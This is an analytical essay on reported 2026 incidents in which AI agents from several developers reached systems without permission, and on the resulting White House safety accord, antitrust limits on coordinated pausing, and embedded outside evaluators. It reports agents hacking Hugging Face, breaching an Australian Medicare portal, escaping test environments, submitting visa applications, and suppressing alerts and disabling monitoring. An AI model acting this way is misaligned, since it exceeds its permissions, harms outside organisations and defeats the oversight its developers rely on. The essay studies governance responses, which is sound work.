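During 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached computer systems their developers had not meant them to touch. An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using software and often the internet. The incidents caused no mass casualties, so they are closer to the reactor accident at Three Mile Island than to Rana Plaza. On 29 September, leaders of six companies signed a joint safety text at the White House. Judging by older industries, one would expect competitors to agree on something new, and outsiders to be unable to enforce it unless they had helped write it.

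### What happened, and how it became public

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's agents hacked it autonomously. Duball says in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that this hack prompted the latest push for safety measures. By 6 August OpenAI had described how its agents coordinated during the incident, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

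In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026).

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic's Claude models also got into other organisations' systems without permission in four cases, after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta disclosed a testing incident too. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026).

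Much of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies themselves. Anyone in Savar could see that Rana Plaza had collapsed, but a developer may be the only one to notice when its model acts outside its limits during a test. The three-month delay over Medicare shows that an affected government can remain unaware even when its own system is breached.

On 29 September, the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Similarly, at the Spectrum sweater factory in 2005, a worker reported cracks in a wall and managers sent him back to work.

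### Calls to slow down

By September, several leaders of frontier AI companies publicly supported slower development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was the most insistent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was moving toward the same position. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. The next day, Altman told CNBC that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

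Despite these statements, OpenAI launched products designed to make its AI more persistent and independent on the same day as Altman's interview. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) adds that the company had delayed its stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions, while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw no conflict between innovation and safety. President Trump described AI as a race with China that would have a winner and a loser, and said he would not support "guardrails".

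Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued four of them on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

The calls are good evidence that the incidents, or fear of worse ones, had made some rivals willing to accept limits, but weaker evidence about what the companies would sign. Altman described what OpenAI was doing by itself, and a company can abandon a unilateral decision as easily as it made it.

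### How the accord was written

The government had already tried voluntary arrangements that year. A June executive order invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models during a 30-day review. The order gave the agencies no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In early August, a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others produced another voluntary framework, which the government kept private.

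Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the September text, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico. The idea came out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to him at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed it with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the other guests before a White House lunch on 29 September. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

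Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both had signed the White House commitments of 2023.

Trump published the accord that evening as a page of text and a page of signatures. Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out that "super intelligence" is simply the president's preferred name for AI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control:

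1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team, with enough authority to do the job, that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
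3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text adds that lawmakers or regulators might eventually have reason to make these measures compulsory.

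The incidents plainly influenced the first commitment, which mentions hacking. The fourth might also have helped at OpenAI, because a board committee could receive warnings that executives ignore. But several signatories had been asking for an obligation to slow down or hold back models, and none of the four commitments includes one. The Seoul commitments of 2024 at least included a conditional promise to do so.

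### The task force and its deadlines

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that the companies understood they had to police themselves. He promised to appoint people to watch over it, and on 4 October he announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of three vice chairs. Its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

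The task force's first action, in mid-October, was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. It did so because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Gold calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", poor fixes or a failure to take responsibility, which fairly describes what went wrong over Medicare. They are also planning a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and other breaches.

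On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Clayton and the national cyber director took charge of a working group on the accord. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026).

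The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. But the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

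The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. The meeting took place amid alarm over an AI breakthrough that might threaten older encryption, but officials and companies said recent discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

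None of these deadlines had passed by early December. Anthropic and OpenAI may need to do little to meet the auditor deadline, because both had announced by mid-November that outside evaluators would work inside their companies.

### The accord against the four requirements

A binding commitment needs specific obligations, independent inspection, an outsider entitled to complain, and a forum whose decisions courts enforce. The December deadlines mainly helped make the obligations specific.

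| Commitment | Deadline | Can a stranger tell whether the company complied? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Process announced by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January | Yes for the announcement, but not for the quality of the controls, since the companies write the standards | The internal team and the auditor |
| Internal team | Formed by 31 December | Partly: the team's existence is easy to confirm, its authority is not | The auditor and the board committee |
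| Outside auditor | Hired by 31 December | Yes for the hiring, but the audit itself has no due date | The board committee |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January | Only if the company announces the meeting, and a missed aim is not clearly a breach | Nobody outside the company |

An arbitrator could easily rule on the deadlines, which cover hiring, meeting and announcing, but the clauses on safety itself are much vaguer. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", which nobody has defined, and there is no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. The demand that oversight staff have enough authority is as hard to judge as the promise to empower safety teams in the White House commitments of 2023.

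The accord calls both the auditor and the board committee "independent," but neither meets the definition of independent inspection. Each company will hire its own auditor, an arrangement that had no detectable effect on accidents or emissions when the chemical industry adopted it. RINA, the classification society that certified the tanker Erika before it broke up, also worked for a paying client. Directors on the committee can be independent of the company's managers, but they still owe their duties to the company.

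The task force could improve on this without new legislation. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation hired the auditors from a common budget, it would resemble INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, where a utility doesn't choose its inspectors or pay them alone. But INPO also had the backing of an insurer and a federal regulator, which a new AI body would lack at first.

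The accord lacks the last two requirements. Duball found no enforcement mechanism, and Stan notes that the text sets no penalties. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so even if the president's signature makes the government a party that could complain, officials have nothing to enforce.

Officials do have powers from other sources. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could go after people who misuse AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, though he put its chairman in the task force's leadership five days later. Criminal law covers hacking, but it does not require a company to hire an auditor by December 31. The class action that followed the Hugging Face incident is also based on a computer-fraud law, not the accord.

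The accord therefore does less than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which specifies how often the company must report on its models and how recent the information must be. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The accord may mainly extend those steps to signatories that had promised less and give six competitors the same dates.

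### A first step, or a substitute for law

The accord's defenders present it as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and something the whole industry could agree on. Amodei, who wants much more, also called it "a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. The December meeting gives the defenders some support. Semafor, as quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, which Semafor still called nonbinding.

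The AI companies agreed on dates in nine weeks, while the chemical industry took about seven years after ratifying Responsible Care to set a deadline for its practices. But the AI companies' dates are mostly for setting things up.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said on X that, thanks to Trump's leadership, the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. He did not talk about next steps, and Basu reads his post as a declaration that the job is done. If that view prevails in the White House, the sentence about future laws will have little effect, because it says only that codifying the steps "may make sense".

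Critics object to relying on the companies at all. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubts that self-policing deserves so much faith, and expects the consequences of hacking incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. Speaker Johnson, whose conversation with Zuckerberg started the process, said that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

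It is hard to show that the accord displaced a law, because the president opposed one before he signed the accord and Congress had not agreed on one. The accord may make it easier to keep opposing a law, since officials can now point to auditors and deadlines when someone asks what they are doing. The threat of government action was probably one reason tanker owners wrote a contract that let claimants go to arbitration. AI companies faced only a weak threat in September 2026. Hours before they signed, Trump publicly promised never to stifle the technology.

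Responsible Care did not stop Congress from passing tougher laws, which weakens one of the critics' arguments. Industry schemes seem to have affected enforcement more, since regulators cut back some inspections of chemical and nuclear plants. If Congress passes an AI safety law, regulators could treat the accord's audits as a reason to inspect less themselves, even though each auditor works for the company it audits.

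## Whether competition law lets rival AI companies agree on safety

The 2026 White House accord does not commit its signatories to slow down, and a joint promise to do so might have been illegal. Courts and regulators that enforce competition law (antitrust law in the United States) are very suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back their products, even when their motives are good.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

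Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts mostly use one of two tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

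If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, the agreement is usually illegal "per se", meaning a court will condemn it without asking why the companies made it. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harms. Only benefits to competition count, such as a better or cheaper product, and it is unclear whether a court would accept a lower risk of catastrophe as one.

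Both tests apply only to agreements. A company that slows down on its own, as Anthropic did in November 2026, does not violate Section 1, and neither do rivals that only watch and copy one another.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce antitrust law. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases and can claim three times their losses. A sympathetic administration therefore cannot remove the legal risk by declining to sue.

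### Four kinds of agreement

Sharing safety findings is probably the least risky kind of agreement. Two companies that tell each other how a model evaded its monitors would very likely be judged under the rule of reason and would probably win. The risk grows if they also exchange release dates or pricing plans. Felstead notes that access to a rival's unreleased model could reveal commercial plans even if nobody meant to share them.

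Common testing standards already have some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research contracts and, since 2004, to organisations that write standards. Joint ventures and standards organisations that notify the government can also limit any damages they owe to actual losses, instead of triple that amount. But the act's protection for joint ventures does not cover agreements that restrict the sale of the members' products. Companies could therefore use the act to write a common test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but probably not to agree that nobody will sell a model that fails.

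The legal risk of a shared inspector depends on what happens after a bad result. An inspector who reports the result to the developer or to a government does much the same job as a testing body. An inspector could also reduce the risk of sharing information by examining every company's models without showing any company its rivals' secrets. If one company's bad result obliges the others to stop work, the arrangement becomes a joint pause, which is the riskiest of the four arrangements because it restricts output.

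Legal uncertainty can discourage even cooperation that carries less legal risk. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. He said the same concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites his testimony in support of a bill that its authors helped develop, though they accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. Antitrust law has not stopped all cooperation, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models.

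### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most detailed plan for a joint pause in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models and publication of related research.
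4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The third step creates most of the antitrust problem, because one company's failed test keeps another company's product off the market. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

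| Version | What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have not agreed on anything |
| Mutual auditor | A contract between each company and the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails | Substantial, though the companies could argue for the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the companies themselves | High, because a court could treat it as an automatically illegal limit on output |
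| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for the pause itself, because the companies are obeying the law |

The companies' best argument against automatic illegality comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about college football. The Court applied the rule of reason, a more lenient test, to limits on televised games because college sport cannot exist unless rivals agree on some rules. AI companies could argue that they, too, need common safety rules. But the Court still struck down the television limits, so the companies could still lose under that test.

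An earlier case is worse for AI companies that want to agree on safety. A society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence in 1978, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more charitable to a monitored pause, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. The distinction is reasonable, but unsafe buildings can hurt passers-by too. A company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, even if they expect to win.

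Felstead also points out that the features that would make a pause work would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. These include a firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, verification, and consequences for a company that breaks the commitment. They overlap heavily with the four requirements for a binding commitment, so antitrust law pushes companies towards the version of a pause that is easiest to abandon. Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle to binding commitments such as those on inspection, testing and reporting, which do not limit what a company may sell.

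### The waiver request and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to coordinate to limit the rate of AI progress. Amodei thought the American government should mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Elon Musk replied publicly that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also said they agreed.

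Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Altman's view that OpenAI could begin the work without an exemption or new legislation. On 15 September the company said it was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Altman and Amodei could both be right, because safety work involves several kinds of agreement. The companies probably didn't need a waiver to compare test results, but they had good reason to want one before discussing a limit on the pace of development.

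Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The subscribers do not object to any company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint also uses the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Using the request this way could discourage other companies from asking openly whether a safety agreement would be lawful.

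The court will have to decide whether the replies committed anyone to do what the essay proposed or only expressed agreement with it. The subscribers also have to show harm. They argue that they pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. But they concede in the complaint that the alleged agreement, formed only in September, had not yet affected the products on sale.

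The case is at an early stage. By 3 October the companies had not responded to the complaint, and the court had not certified a class, the step that would let the four subscribers sue on behalf of others. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

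Federal officials have not been receptive to the request for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time. By October the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term implies that leading companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request "a ruse".

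In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven answers. Six opposed a formal exemption, and five supported or were open to official guidance. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, argued that agencies should never accept less competition in exchange for other social benefits. A third thought the government should regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had shown they would not put safety first.

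### Precedents in clothing and in Europe

In December 2011 the Justice Department told the Worker Rights Consortium, which later helped to draft the 2012 Bangladesh agreement, that it had no present intention of challenging the Consortium's proposed Designated Suppliers Program. Under the proposal, universities would require the makers of clothing with their logos to buy only from factories that met certain labour standards, including a living wage.

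The letter is an encouraging precedent for agreements on how companies make their products, but a weak one for a pause. University clothing is a small part of the clothing market, and shoppers who disliked the price of a university sweatshirt could buy a plain one. Customers would have no such alternative if every leading AI company stopped releasing new models.

The Bangladesh Accord required rival brands to cut off uncooperative factories together. American courts use the term "group boycott" for a joint refusal to buy, and they sometimes treat such boycotts as automatically illegal. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that they should not always do so.

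Several features of the accord made a boycott easier to defend under competition law. An independent inspector ordered the repairs, factories received warnings first, and the accord did not set a common price or publicly reveal which brands used which factory. Brands could move their orders to other factories, so the boycott did not have to reduce the supply of clothes. An AI accord could copy the independent inspector and the warnings, but a joint pause would deliberately reduce supply.

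The European Commission offers companies more explicit guidance. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors have a chapter on sustainability agreements, which covers social goals such as labour rights as well as the environment. A common sustainability standard is unlikely to break EU competition law if it meets six conditions:

- Any interested competitor can take part in developing it.
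- Nobody has to adopt it.
- Companies that adopt it remain free to do more.
- Companies exchange only the sensitive commercial information that the standard requires.
- Companies that did not help to write it can still use it on fair terms.
- It does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or else the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

A common testing standard could probably meet these conditions, although the Commission did not write them for AI safety. The leading developers together would very likely exceed the 20% limit, so they would have to show that the standard had little effect on price or quality. They would struggle to show this for a joint pause, because customers would have to wait for better models.

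Companies can also defend a restrictive agreement in Europe if its benefits reach the consumers it affects. The European Commission counts some benefits to society as a whole when the people who benefit largely overlap with those consumers. That could help AI companies, since their customers would be among the victims of a catastrophe. They would still need persuasive evidence that an agreed pause reduced the risk, and European approval would not protect them in an American court.

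### What each remedy would protect

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, such as the one the Worker Rights Consortium received. The letter states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. It does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Just Security adds that reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent security problem. The delay matters much less for a standing accord that companies spend months negotiating.

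General guidelines would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on possible new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to promise not to challenge certain joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity, and the Mercatus Center asked for more certainty about safety testing and standards. Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, as Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, so his doubts about an exemption may not extend to guidance. Guidelines would still leave companies open to private and state lawsuits.

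A statute could protect them from those lawsuits as well. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of information about cyberattacks, but companies remained nervous until Congress passed an exemption in 2015. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with two members of the House, introduced a similar bill for AI on 23 July 2026. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would cover six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons and humans losing the ability to oversee or disable an AI system. It would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI.

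The bill would require companies to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. If challenged, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. That could be hard, because a pause that reduces risk may also save a company money or protect its lead. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law, and a court could also stop a delay likely to make the risks worse. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

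Making the government a party to an accord would not by itself protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that officials' approval does not make an agreement lawful unless Congress has given them the power to authorise it. The president's signature on the 2026 White House accord would therefore not protect a slowdown that the companies later added to it. Congress granted such a power in the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors to meet defence needs. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An AI agreement would need officials to find a sufficient threat to national defence, which seems unlikely from an administration that calls the companies' request an attempt to keep out competitors.

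A law that required companies to pause under stated conditions would remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. It would also let a regulator or court enforce the pause. An antitrust exemption would only permit the companies to agree, so they would still need a contract that outsiders could enforce.

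## Who could inspect AI companies and punish a breach

Competition law leaves AI companies fairly free to agree on inspection, testing and reporting, but they would still need someone to inspect them and someone able to punish a breach. The Bangladesh Accord is only a partial model, because the clothing brands that signed it made commitments about factories they didn't own. If a factory owner ignored the engineers, the brands could move their orders to another factory. An AI company would be making commitments about its own models and computers, with no signatory above it that could withdraw orders.

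The union's role is also hard to fill. Garment workers could see the cracks in their buildings and were the ones in danger. An AI developer's staff may notice a problem first, but the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. The OpenAI staff who reportedly warned their executives before the hacking began had nothing like the unions' right to arbitration. Port inspection is the easiest of the three to replace, because a government can keep a model out of its market much as port inspectors hold a ship.

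### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders can already inspect some of what these companies do, at the companies' invitation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions.

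OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI said each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. The company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies chose their own evaluators. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators and the largest user of its coding tool. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's share would be about $200 million a year, roughly 18 times what the whole Bangladesh Accord cost to run. Anthropic said that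 pooled or government money would be a better way to fund evaluators, but that neither source existed yet.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing mainly that the evaluator METR is not independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI companies' staff, and Gyges argues that part of its funding can be traced to investors in Anthropic. Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

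Anthropic's power to end the access seems the strongest of these objections, although Gyges gives it the least weight. Staff numbers matter less, because INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, inspected a whole power plant with about 20 people. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it has looked weaker since 5 November, when METR published a disagreement with the company about one of its danger thresholds. But METR and Anthropic agreed that the actual risk was low, so the disagreement had little consequence for Anthropic. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a company should stop.

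### What METR could see and what it could publish

The disagreement arose from the most detailed outside review of a frontier AI company so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and time with researchers who could explain them. For a 2025 review, METR had worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews. In 2026, Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

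In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers cannot check this conclusion because Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them.

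Redaction had mattered less earlier in the year. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. One likely reason for the difference is that the later study concerned the speed of research, which rivals would want to understand.

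| | Accord engineers in a garment factory | METR inside Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | A chief inspector hired by brands and unions together | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can see | The building, and any test results the engineers required | Internal tools and records, with some limits | Whatever falls within the agreed scope |
| What the company can hold back from publication | Nothing in the inspection report | Some sensitive findings | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay |
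| What follows a bad finding | Repair deadlines, then loss of orders | Publicity | Publicity |

Anyone could read a factory's inspection report and its repair deadlines, but METR's readers get a conclusion and a description of what is missing. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A photograph of a cracked column does not help a competitor or a burglar, but an account of how a company trains its models might help a rival go faster, and a list of security weaknesses would help a thief. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping rivals go faster, and admitted that they made METR's work harder to check. But the company under inspection decides what to redact. INPO's reports were secret too, but the federal regulator's inspectors read them. If officials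 could read METR's unredacted findings, AI companies could keep secrets from their rivals without keeping the evidence from everyone able to act on it.

### What an inspector can verify

An inspector can use records such as dated test logs to check whether a company ran the tests it promised on the model it later released, and whether it ran them before the release. An inspector can also check security by seeing who has access to a model's weights and hiring people to try to steal them. METR has already attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, which is a more demanding check than reading a policy.

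Incident reports are perhaps the most useful thing to check, because a company has an obvious reason to leave some out. According to California's complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public. An inspector with access to the internal list would have found the difference by comparing the two totals.

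Inspectors who rely on a company's records may miss what the company itself failed to notice. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. In October OpenAI also disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Factory inspections did not carry this risk, because an owner might lie to an engineer but the building could not switch off the engineer's instruments. Inspectors of AI companies would need to test whether the logs are complete before relying on them.

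Establishing whether a model is safe is much harder. Anthropic promises extra precautions once AI speeds up its research by a certain amount, and its public report in August put the speedup below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both organisations had looked at much the same private evidence.

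From METR's figures, an arbitrator could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had passed a twofold acceleration. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, which combine the results of many tests, gave an estimate of about 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the tasks' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

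METR could tell whether the company's public account matched its private one. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report put the central estimate just below two and said it "seems plausible" that Anthropic exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". People can see that a public statement left out the company's own doubts without agreeing on whether a model is safe.

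### Who could make a breach costly

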